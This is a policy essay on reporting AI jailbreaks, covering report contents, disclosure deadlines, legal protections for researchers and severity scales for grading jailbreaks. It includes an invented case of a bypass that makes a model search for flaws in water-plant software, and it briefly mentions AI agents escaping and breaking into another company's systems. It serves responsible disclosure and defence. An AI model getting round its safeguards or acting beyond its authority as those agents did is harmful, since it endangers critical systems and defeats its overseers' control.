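- the dates and times of the tests, with session numbers so that the developer can find them in its logs
- the conditions, such as the type of account, the tools connected to the model and the length of the session
- the number of attempts and successes, including every failure
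- the baseline comparison, with the names of the other models and tools and whether they needed the bypass
- the harmful task that became possible and the systems at risk, described in general terms
- other models that share the weakness, and any sign that someone else knows about it
- the researcher's employer, funding and interest in the outcome
- who may read the report, how they must store it, and when the researcher plans to publish

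The technique for exploiting the vulnerability should be in a separate encrypted file for named people who need it to reproduce the finding. The rest of the report is usually enough for officials to decide whether the vulnerability is a concern.

Most reporting forms identify a model only by name, though the same model may behave differently in a company's app and in a third party's coding tool. Only CERT/CC and Google ask about plans to publish, though the people who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that knowing these plans is critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

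A success rate is more reliable when it is based on more attempts. If a bypass works three times out of five, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 88% (a 95% Wilson interval). If it works 31 times out of 50, the range narrows to about 48% to 74%. At a trial of flaw reporting at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, participants prepared statistically valid reports and an independent panel settled disputes. Most researchers can't do all of that alone, but they can at least report how many of their attempts failed.

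### How long to wait and what to publish

The 90 days that software makers often get to fix a flaw would usually be too long for a bypass, because the developer of a hosted model can update its safeguards for everyone at once. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the June order, under extraordinary pressure. The coordinated case in 2025 involved seven companies and took 50 days. A default of 45 days seems reasonable for a bypass, with more time if the developer is making real progress and less if attackers are already using the bypass. Flaws that expose weights or let agents escape may require a lab to rebuild its systems, so 90 days is a better starting point for those.

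Google would presumably object to the deadline, since it says fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, but about different jailbreaks. The deadline only has to give a developer enough time to make a particular bypass much harder to use, not to solve the general problem.

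For an open-weight model, the researcher should delay publication only until the likely targets have had time to prepare, and should leave the technique out of the published report.

Details of a vulnerability can also leak before the planned disclosure. In October 2026, researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI reported two severe flaws in PHP, software that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to The Hacker News, they planned to disclose the details on October 22, but the details leaked on October 20. PHP's maintainers published the flaws and fixes the next day. The fixes were already almost ready, which helped. Researchers and labs should likewise agree early on what they will say if a technique leaks before the deadline.

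A researcher who has signed a nondisclosure agreement may be unable to hold a lab to a disclosure deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let these agreements cover prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, and to notify governments and other affected labs at any time. Until labs change their terms, a researcher should read those terms before submitting anything.

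Strict terms may also lead to more careless publication, because a frustrated researcher can just post the finding. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Without a report checked by a neutral party, the public had little basis for deciding who was right.

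Publishing a vulnerability shows users and the companies that build on a model what can go wrong, but *To Err is AI* (2024) points out that it also gives attackers a guide to flaws that developers have not yet adequately fixed. A summary that gives the affected models, the general kind of danger, the dates, and the attack's success rate before and after the fix can provide most of the benefit with much less of the harm. Other labs and qualified testers can get the attack prompts privately.

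### An invented case

Suppose that on January 11, 2027, a university researcher named Ines finds a prompt wording that makes Alder's public model search for serious flaws in software that controls water plants. Alder is the largest of the invented labs, and its safeguards normally block such searches. The maker of one such program has given Ines permission to test the program and a confidential list of ten flaws that it is already fixing.

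With the bypass, Alder's model finds seven of the ten flaws. Given a plain request, two other public models find two and three, and an ordinary scanner finds one. Together, these other tools find only three different flaws, so the bypass adds four that an attacker could not easily have found otherwise. With the bypass, Alder's model also finds an eleventh flaw that the maker did not know about. The wording works in 31 of 50 new sessions. After checking that the labs' terms permit it, Ines briefly tries the wording on other models and gets past the safeguards of four more labs, including Cedar.

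The gain is real and the targets are essential services, so she treats the finding as a national security matter.

| Date (2027) | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 11 | Ines finds the bypass, encrypts her notes and tells nobody who does not need to know |
| January 12–14 | She counts successes, runs the comparisons and checks other labs' models |
| January 15 | She sends the same report to Alder and CERT/CC, asking CERT/CC to alert CISA and contact the other four labs; she reports the eleventh flaw separately to the software's maker |
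| January 19 | Alder reproduces the bypass and finds no earlier use of it in its logs |
| January 20 | CERT/CC notifies the other four labs |
| January 29 | Alder introduces a new classifier |
| February 2 | Ines tests the fix, and the bypass works once in 50 sessions |
| February 19 | Three of the other labs have fixes; the fifth lab has sent only an automated reply |
| February 24 | The software's maker releases a patch for the eleventh flaw, well before its 90-day deadline of April 15 |
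| March 1 | The 45 days end, and Ines and CERT/CC publish a summary without the wording |

Ines's retest is encouraging, but one success in 50 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. She would need roughly 300 sessions without a success to support a claim that the fix blocks 99% of attempts. Alder can run those more cheaply than she can, and CAISI could check them.

If Alder's logs had shown that accounts linked to a foreign government were already using the wording, the case would have become an incident on January 19. Alder would have had to block those accounts and warn water plant operators within hours, and the labs would have had to finish their fixes before February.

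If Ines had told only Alder, an attacker who knew the wording could have moved to any of the other four labs' models on January 29. If she had telephoned an official, he might have heard that Alder's model could hack water plants but nothing about the other labs or the comparison. If she had worked for Cedar, she would have had a reason to stress Alder's failure and leave out Cedar's.

The hard decision is whether to name the fifth lab in the summary. Naming it would tell attackers which lab to target, but leaving it out would keep its customers from learning that they rely on a model with a known weakness, and would reward the lab for ignoring its mail. Ines and CERT/CC should probably name it, since they are withholding the wording, and give CISA a few days' notice so that an official can try calling the lab first.

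## Protecting the researcher who reports

Ines, the invented researcher, checked the labs' terms before she tried her wording on their models. Many real researchers who checked would find that the terms prohibit their test, or would be unable to tell whether they do. Some tests may also break federal law. A safe harbor is a promise, by contract or by law, not to punish research done in good faith under stated conditions. Some labs now offer one, but it covers only some of a researcher's risks.

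### Losing the account

The most likely penalty for a researcher is an account ban. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized existing work. It gave no refunds and made opening a new account harder by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

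This evidence is mostly anecdotal. The researchers who collected it withheld the details of most cases to protect the people involved. They also heard mainly from people who went ahead with their tests, so they could not count those who gave up. But the fear of losing an account is reasonable, because a researcher often needs the same account for other work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the labs' position as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

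Longpre and colleagues proposed a "technical safe harbor". A lab could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers and give them access through traceable keys. Or it could keep control of access but offer a transparent appeals process and restore the accounts of people found to be doing honest research.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives invited testers free access to a version of the company's latest model for authorized attacks. Anthropic promises other researchers that it will not take legal action over research that follows its public bounty policy, but it could still ban them.

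### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access, and it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits.

It is unclear whether a jailbreak violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had searched a license plate database for money, because he was entitled to access the database even though he misused it. By analogy, a customer who types a forbidden request into a model is misusing access she already has. However, the Court left open whether a contract can set the limits of access, and a lab could argue that a safety classifier is a technical barrier. Longpre and colleagues recount that OpenAI made a similar argument when it tried to get The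 New York Times's copyright suit dismissed, accusing the newspaper of hacking.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

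This policy would probably protect Ines from federal prosecution under the CFAA, but it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It also covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability." A jailbreak that helps people break into water plants fits that description fairly well, but a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm does not. The labs' own classifications could also count against researchers. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks from its policy on technical security vulnerabilities, and an opposing lawyer could quote that exclusion to argue that the research was not about security.

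### Section 1201 of the copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The owner can sue, and breaking the lock willfully for commercial gain is a crime.

The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions, and one covers good-faith security research. But when the software runs on someone else's computer, the exemption requires the operator's authorization. The lab or its cloud provider operates the computers that run a hosted model, so the researcher again needs a company's permission.

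In 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected a separate exemption for research on generative AI. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. This reasoning suggests that an ordinary jailbreak, which consists only of words, may not circumvent an access control at all. Someone who gets around a technical limit to extract part of a model's weights faces more legal risk.

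### Keeping dangerous output

A successful test can leave the researcher in possession of harmful output. Longpre and colleagues point out that a lab's promise not to sue does not help if possessing that output is a crime. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, because federal law has no research exception for possessing it. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidelines for testing that may produce illegal content and, where appropriate, write a safe harbor into statute.

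American law is more lenient about text. Having a model's instructions for a weapon is not usually a crime in itself, but it is a federal crime to give someone instructions for making a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction knowing that the person intends to use them for a violent crime. A researcher runs little risk of this by keeping the answers encrypted and sending them only to the developer. Posting them in a chat group gives the researcher less control over who reads them.

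The labs' rules on retaining data were not written for jailbreak reports, which need transcripts to prove a jailbreak's success rate. Anthropic tells bounty researchers not to "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain any data" they collect, which makes sense for customer records that someone finds by accident. A better rule would let the researcher keep encrypted transcripts until the developer has reproduced the finding. She would then delete the harmful answers and keep the prompts and the counts.

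### Sharing a finding with a foreign colleague

The deemed export rule, which covered Anthropic's foreign staff in June, could also cover a researcher who shows a finding to a foreign colleague in the same office. The rule applies only if the finding counts as controlled technology. A prompt that gets past a classifier probably doesn't, but a detailed method for building an attack, which a jailbroken model might produce, could.

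Security researchers have faced this problem before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software," largely because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They covered both the systems for making and operating such software and the technology for developing it. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as that technology, so a researcher might have needed a license to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product.

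Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's paper on Fable 5, served on the U.S. expert group that spent years renegotiating the text. She writes for Luta Security that the text had inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defense. One effect came in 2015, when HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because moving the flaws across borders was legally difficult. The Commerce Department proposed an American version of the controls that year, but researchers and companies objected and the department never finalized it.

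In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the technology controls, and the American rules that took effect in 2022 include both exemptions. The disclosure exemption covers communication with people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix. Ines could rely on it to report a flaw to a foreign software maker, but it is less clear whether she could rely on it to ask a friend in Paris for a second opinion. A separate American license exception covers many other exchanges, with tighter limits for countries such as China and Russia.

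Export rules generally don't apply to published information. A researcher may therefore be free to publish a technique even if she would need legal advice before emailing it to a foreign expert, which gives her a reason to publish too early.

Moussouris cites the episode as a warning about the June order, which controlled the models themselves. The comparison has limits, because Wassenaar was a general rule that many countries negotiated, while the June order was a sudden measure against one company. The episode is more useful as a lesson in drafting, because defenders waited four years for an exemption that the negotiators could have included at the start. Any new control on attack techniques or model access should exempt good-faith reporting from the first day and specify whom a researcher may consult before she finishes her report.

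### What the labs and HackerOne promise

Longpre and colleagues also drafted a legal safe harbor for labs to adopt. A lab would treat good-faith research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms that prohibit the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the lab would make it known that she had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its own safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities after reading an early draft, although its scope remained ambiguous.

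On January 20, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard terms for protecting researchers. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant the terms to build on the Justice Department's policy. A company that adopts them agrees to authorize the research, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers against third-party claims. According to HackerOne, the company cannot decide on its own that someone acted in bad faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards.

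These are much better terms than a simple promise not to sue, but each company has to opt in. The protection also covers only systems the company owns or controls. If Ines tested Alder's model through another company's coding tool, Alder's promise would not bind that company. To compare models from several labs, she would need a promise from each.

The labs' own terms vary considerably:

| Developer and program | Protection for jailbreak research | Publication | Payment |
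|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty policy of May 2026 | Unclear; jailbreaks are out of scope, but Anthropic welcomes them by email | After Anthropic confirms in writing | None for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, invited biology program | Anthropic authorizes accepted testers | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, public rules as of November 2025 | Safe harbor for research that follows the rules | After OpenAI authorizes it, with a target of 90 days | Usually none |
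| OpenAI, invited biology program | Private program for accepted testers | Nondisclosure agreement covers all findings | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Google | Jailbreaks are outside its bounty program | No agreed process | None |

OpenAI makes the clearest public promise, expressly extending its safe harbor to research on "model issues," although its regular bounty program does not pay for jailbreaks. The broader safety program that OpenAI (2026) opened in March also excludes jailbreaks but covers agents that an attacker can hijack. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward in its private biology program from $25,000 to $50,000.

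Anthropic's position is less clear. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of models but invites reports of jailbreaks. The safe harbor covers research done "in accordance with" the policy, so a researcher cannot be sure that it covers adversarial testing. Anthropic also decides in its "sole determination" whether the researcher acted in good faith. It has at least opened a separate program for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

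The disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) closed in May had adopted HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research, but the program's policy kept the "sole determination" wording that HackerOne's standard rejects. The May listing for the bounty program that replaced it marked neither that safe harbor nor HackerOne's AI version as adopted. The omission may be clerical, but researchers should not have to guess, and Anthropic could resolve this by adopting the AI version.

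Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company left jailbreaks out of its program. They typically affect only the user's own session, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, so Google cannot easily pay the first person to report one. These are good reasons not to offer a bounty, but they do not justify withholding a safe harbor, because a company can promise not to sue researchers without determining whether their reports are duplicates.

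Anthropic's public policy also bars researchers from revealing a vulnerability to any "third party" without the company's written confirmation. It allows them to report similar flaws to other companies, but it states no exception for CERT/CC or the government. A researcher who reported a national security finding to the developer and officials on the same day might therefore lose her protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a right to notify governments at any time, which would solve this problem if labs extended it to coordinators such as CERT/CC.

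### Employees and confidentiality agreements

An employee who reports a vulnerability in her own company's model risks losing her job, and a promise not to sue hackers doesn't protect her from being fired. She needs a whistleblower law that also addresses the confidentiality agreement she probably signed.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, or from using contracts to silence them. These employees can report to a federal authority, the state attorney general or a manager with power to act. They must reasonably believe either that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act.

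An Anthropic safety engineer who had taken the "fix this code" finding to CAISI in June would have struggled to show a danger on that scale. She would have had a better case if Anthropic had broken its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. California's general whistleblower law might also protect employees outside the safety team who report a legal violation. Neither route clearly covers an honest report of a moderately serious jailbreak at a company that has broken no rules.

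The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already limits confidentiality agreements somewhat. It gives people immunity from liability under trade secret law for confidentially telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. But a model vulnerability is not usually a violation of law, and the immunity does not expressly cover breach of contract claims.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, comes closer to what is needed. It would protect employees and contractors who report either a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. A weakness that exposes model weights fits the first category, while a serious jailbreak would have to fall under the second. Employers could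 not make workers waive these rights by contract. Representative Obernolte introduced a House version, which may explain why his FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower clause.

Outside testers in a lab's private program are less protected than employees because they sign a confidentiality agreement but generally do not count as employees under SB 53. If a lab ignored a dangerous biology jailbreak, a tester who reported it to CAISI could be in breach of contract. Congress could fix this by making any agreement unenforceable to the extent that it prevents someone from confidentially reporting a serious model vulnerability to a designated agency. Labs could still prohibit testers from disclosing the technique publicly.

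### Whether a safe harbor shelters attackers

Critics may worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that their safe harbor depends on conduct, which investigators can examine afterwards, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection. This is a good answer for the promise not to sue. A foreign intelligence officer has little reason to fear a civil lawsuit from an American lab, so removing that threat would hardly encourage him.

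The objection is stronger against protecting accounts. If a lab had to keep an account open while it investigated, an attacker could claim to be a researcher and keep using the account. A lab should be able to suspend a suspicious account immediately, provided it reviews the case within a few days and restores an honest researcher's access. Researchers who registered their projects beforehand could get a faster review. A temporary suspension would still interrupt some legitimate work, but would be much less damaging than a permanent ban without an appeal.

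The usual conditions would also exclude most impostors. Suppose Alder finds that an account has used a jailbreak to attack a hospital's login page in 400 sessions over two months. The account's owner says he was doing research, but he never reported the jailbreak and the hospital never agreed to the test, so he would not be protected. Ines reported her finding within four days, had permission from the software's maker, and encrypted her notes. Alder could check most of this from its logs and her report.

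Each condition needs careful wording, because a lab could also use it against an honest researcher:

- **Scope:** The safe harbor should list the systems people may test and include behavior that the usage policy normally prohibits. Otherwise it would exclude every jailbreak.
- **Prompt notice:** Researchers need a few days to confirm a result. A deadline of one week after confirmation would allow this without letting someone use a jailbreak for months and report it only when caught.
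- **No harm to third parties:** Tests should run on the researcher's own systems or with the owner's permission. Finding a flaw in software is not permission to attack the companies that use it.
- **Limits on retained output:** Researchers should keep only what they need to prove the finding, and store it securely.

Labs also exclude anyone who makes threats or demands payment. This is sensible, but a lab could describe an ordinary publication deadline as a threat. The terms should explicitly allow researchers to announce a 45-day deadline and prohibit them from offering to stay silent for money.

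An impostor could still meet every condition in public and secretly sell the technique to a foreign state. Neither a safe harbor nor a ban on research would expose him, but he would lose his protection if investigators discovered the sale. A lab might also mistake an honest researcher for an impostor, so a court or an independent reviewer should decide disputes about good faith. A federal statute can guarantee this more easily than terms that each lab writes and can change for itself.

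## Grading how serious a finding is

Protecting researchers should bring in more reports, so developers and officials will need a way to identify the urgent ones. They cannot expect to fix everything. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, cites a June 2026 proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

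The Fable 5 shutdown prompted two proposals for grading jailbreaks. CNAS published one on June 26, while the model was still offline. Anthropic published a draft of the other, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, just after the model returned.

### Anthropic's scale

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). A grader finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the scores.

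Two axes describe what an attacker gets. Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other public models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches or greatly speeds up a human expert and could do severe harm. Output that only helps novices scores lower. So does output full of false leads, because the attacker needs expertise to tell which leads are real. Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.

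The other two axes describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the top score if it is public or so obvious that it might as well be. It scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it secret. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes an intermediate score for techniques that a standard red-team effort would find.

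If capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Otherwise, the sum of the axis scores gives a provisional level, which the grader may raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, the lack of any fix in the near term, and a dangerous combination with other open findings. The ban on lowering levels stops a developer from reducing the level after seeing an embarrassing total, but a developer that wants a low level can still choose low scores on the axes. The draft is unclear on whether a grader can raise the level of a finding with zero capability gain.

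Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, which helps justify adding the scores. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point tripled the risk. A jailbreak with two points on one axis and one on another would then carry 3² × 3¹ = 3³, or 27, times the risk of one with no points on either, so adding points would amount to multiplying risks. This also explains the stop at zero, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's tools adds no risk, however many people know about it.

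Mitchell reports the examples at either end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and an example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) that anyone can find in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### The CNAS axes

CNAS also proposes four axes, and three of them resemble Anthropic's.

| CNAS axis | Lowest step | Highest step | Nearest axis in Anthropic's scale |
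|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt | Many prompts across several domains | Breadth, within cybersecurity |
| Depth | A single exchange | Long agentic tasks | Ease of weaponization, in part |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available capabilities | Severe harm otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team | A prompt published openly | Discoverability |

The CNAS axes cover every kind of dangerous help. A prompt that unlocked help with both hacking and biological weapons would reach the top step for universality, while Anthropic's scale would count only the hacking. The CNAS axes also measure depth, which Anthropic's scale mostly leaves out. A jailbreak that keeps working through hours of agentic work can let the model carry out much of an attack, while one that lasts a single exchange leaves most of the work to the attacker.

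CNAS has no axis for reliability. Ines, the hypothetical researcher, found a wording that worked in 31 of 50 sessions. A wording that worked once in 500 could have the same CNAS profile, but it would score lower for ease of weaponization on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic also separates skill at hacking from skill at prompting, so a grader can record that a jailbreak greatly helps experts but is very hard to use.

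CNAS offers no points or total, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic's scale produces a single level that people can compare, but the level doesn't show which axis produced it. Anyone who reports a CJS level should therefore report the four scores too.

### What CVSS leaves out

Anthropic modeled its CJS scale on CVSS, the 0-to-10 scoring system for software flaws. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, regardless of how many tools can find it, so Log4Shell still has a score of 10. A CJS level instead describes what a jailbreak adds on a particular date, so it can fall even if the model doesn't change.

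Resilient Cyber warns against copying the way people have used CVSS. For years, federal agencies set their repair deadlines largely by CVSS score. CVSS severity does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether outsiders can reach the affected system. According to the essay, research has found that fixing flaws by severity alone is no better than picking them at random. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 has since replaced the practice of setting deadlines by score with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

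Both jailbreak proposals lack an axis for whether attackers are already using the technique and one for what the jailbroken model can reach. Resilient Cyber gives the example of the same jailbreak used on a customer service chatbot and on an agent with access to a company's live systems, where the possible damage is different.

Evidence that attackers are using a jailbreak should be easier to get than evidence that they are exploiting a software flaw. Software defenders rely on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The developer of a hosted model can search its own logs, because every attempt passes through its servers. A grader should record the results of that search next to the CJS level.

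### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the capability gain in December 2021 is large, assuming no other tool could yet find the flaw. But if the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, however many companies used the flawed software. A grader would probably have to use discretion to raise the level, because the output was a critical flaw in widely used software.

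Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the finding rates CJS-0. On the CNAS axes, "unlocks" would drop to its lowest level and the other three could stay the same.

The drop to zero is right as a measure of what the jailbreak adds, but the flaw can still cause harm. An attacker with an ordinary scanner can steal data from a company that never updated its logging library.

The grade in the example also covers only one answer, but an attacker with the technique can ask for others. A model that could have found Log4Shell unaided in 2021 might find flaws today that no scanner detects, and a test on Log4Shell would not reveal this. Before giving a technique a zero, the grader should try it on flaws that existing tools miss.

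### The Amazon finding on both scales

Amazon's test of Fable 5 had this weakness because it used known and planted flaws. The table applies the two scales to the finding as Anthropic's defenders and the government each described it.

| Axis | Score on the defenders' account | Score on the government's account | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | Zero, since weaker models found the same flaws | Above zero, since the bypass opened a way to Mythos's abilities | Yes |
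| CJS: breadth | Low: one kind of task, on easy material | Higher, if the wording works on any code | Partly |
| CJS: ease of weaponization | Low: people did several steps by hand | Higher: the prompt takes no skill | Partly |
| CJS: discoverability | High | High | No |
| CNAS: universality | Few prompts | Many prompts in one domain | Partly |
| CNAS: depth | Short exchanges, with people doing the rest | Possibly longer work | Partly |
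| CNAS: unlocks | Already available | Severe harm otherwise out of reach | Yes |
| CNAS: diffusion | Lowest step at first, highest within days | The same | No |

On the defenders' account, the finding is CJS-0 and the next three rows make no difference. If officials could show even a slight gain, all three would count, including a full score for discoverability. A small disagreement about one axis can therefore change the level a lot. With Anthropic's scale, both sides of the June dispute would have seen that the one question they needed to answer was whether the finding gave any gain. The scale alone would not have settled that, but the trial on real, unpatched code that thezvi proposed could have.

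The CNAS axes don't rule out a serious grade when a finding scores zero on one of them. An official could accept that the output was already available and still call the finding serious because so many people knew the prompt. Diffusion rose quickly in this case. Amazon's researchers and a few officials knew the wording on June 11, and by June 16 Willison had posted it on his blog, after the shutdown had made it news.

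Anthropic's rules allow a grader to raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris's warning that nobody could remove the behavior without weakening Fable 5 for defenders could therefore support a higher level. That argument would be weak here, because Anthropic's new classifier now blocks nearly all uses of the reported technique, but it could matter for other jailbreaks that rely on useful defensive work.

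### Attackers with time and skill

Two of Anthropic's axes, discoverability and ease of weaponization, measure the risk from criminals better than the risk from foreign states. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0 for discoverability, and one that needs skilled prompting scores low for ease of weaponization. Both scores lower a jailbreak's total, even though an intelligence service can spend months looking for a technique and hire people who are good at prompting models.

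Ines's finding scores 0 for discoverability as long as she keeps her wording confidential. It would still score 0 if a foreign service had found the same wording a month earlier, because neither she nor Alder would know. The lowest step on CNAS's diffusion scale, a single sophisticated team, has a similar weakness, since that team may work for a hostile government.

Officials assessing what a state attacker could gain should therefore look mainly at capability gain and breadth. The other two axes still help estimate how soon ordinary criminals might catch up. The discretion to raise a level could also cover state attackers, but Anthropic's list of reasons does not mention them, and the discretion is unreliable because someone has to remember to use it.

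### The moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, which keeps changing. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice. The change can also be sudden. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the exploit-development ability of Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners in April, as a step-change over earlier frontier models. A jailbreak that gave the public that ability would have a very large capability gain until comparable models were widely available. Its level could then fall to CJS-0 even if nobody had fixed it.

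This gives a developer some reason to delay a repair. Suppose Alder receives a jailbreak graded High in January and does nothing, and in March a rival's public model starts giving the same help on request. Alder's jailbreak then no longer rates on the scale. To prevent this, the first grade should set the repair deadline, and each grade should include its date and a list of the tools the grader compared.

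The grader also needs a strict definition of "widely available". Some trusted partners can use Mythos 5, and verified defenders get help from OpenAI that ordinary users do not. Counting either as widely available would lower the grade of a jailbreak that gives attackers something they cannot otherwise get.

Comparing each jailbreak with what attackers can already get can hide a rising level of risk, even when the comparison is honest. Suppose the best public model finds 10 of 100 test flaws without a jailbreak, and another model finds 14 when jailbroken. The gain is small, so the developer doesn't fix the jailbreak, and other labs stop blocking that much help because attackers can get it anyway. With the next jailbreak, a model finds 18. After ten such steps, attackers can find 50 flaws, five times as many as at the start, even though no report showed a gain of more than four.

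Anthropic's blocking rules allow this kind of drift. They aim to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so if a rival loosens its safeguards, Anthropic has a reason to loosen its own. Anthropic argues that blocking a search many models can do mostly hinders people trying to fix the flaw. That is a good reason to allow the search in Fable 5, but it doesn't show that the combined risk from all the models is acceptable.

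Graders could address this by reporting capability gain twice, once against today's tools and once against a fixed set, such as those available on June 1, 2026. The first figure would help officials judge whether restricting one model would achieve much. The second would show how much attackers' abilities had grown in total. Because the second figure would somewhat overstate the danger as defenders improved, officials should not treat it as a complete measure of risk.

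0DIN, a program that pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a score that rises when more companies' models are affected. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3D)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models it affects, S is the share of subjects it works on, and D is a rating of the outputs. Each ranges from 0 to 1. V adds 0.5 points for a jailbreak that works on one vendor out of five and 2.5 points for one that works on all five.

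This formula would flag an industry-wide weakness that several labs might each dismiss as nothing special. But it has no term for what attackers can already do. V, M and S alone can raise a jailbreak's score to 7 out of 10 even if its outputs are nearly worthless. The formula would work better as an addition to capability gain than as a replacement for it.

### Stolen weights and escaped agents

Neither Anthropic nor CNAS set out to grade weaknesses that expose a model's weights, and their axes fit such weaknesses poorly. A thief with the weights needs no jailbreak, so the discoverability axis doesn't apply. The theft is also permanent, whereas a developer can retrain a classifier a week after a jailbreak. A scale for these findings would need axes for reversibility and for how much access an intruder would need.

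An escaped agent is even harder to grade this way, because there may be no attacker. Capability gain measures what a person gets from a jailbreak, but nobody used a jailbreak to make OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July. CNAS's depth axis covers long agentic tasks, but only when a jailbreak causes them. A grader would do better to consider which systems the agent can reach, what it can do there without approval, and how quickly someone would notice and stop it.

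OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, is developing a broader system called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents, though its first version concentrates on agents. Resilient Cyber reports that AIVSS is at version 0.8.

### Who should maintain the scale

Anthropic wrote the CJS scale and would also receive grades under it. It began the work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, several of which also sell models. On Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models, the Amazon finding scores zero, the result Anthropic had argued for in June. Independent security experts had made the same comparison, and Amazon, which reported the finding, helped start the scale, so the score isn't proof of bad faith. But a government official who distrusted Anthropic would have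 little reason to accept the grade.

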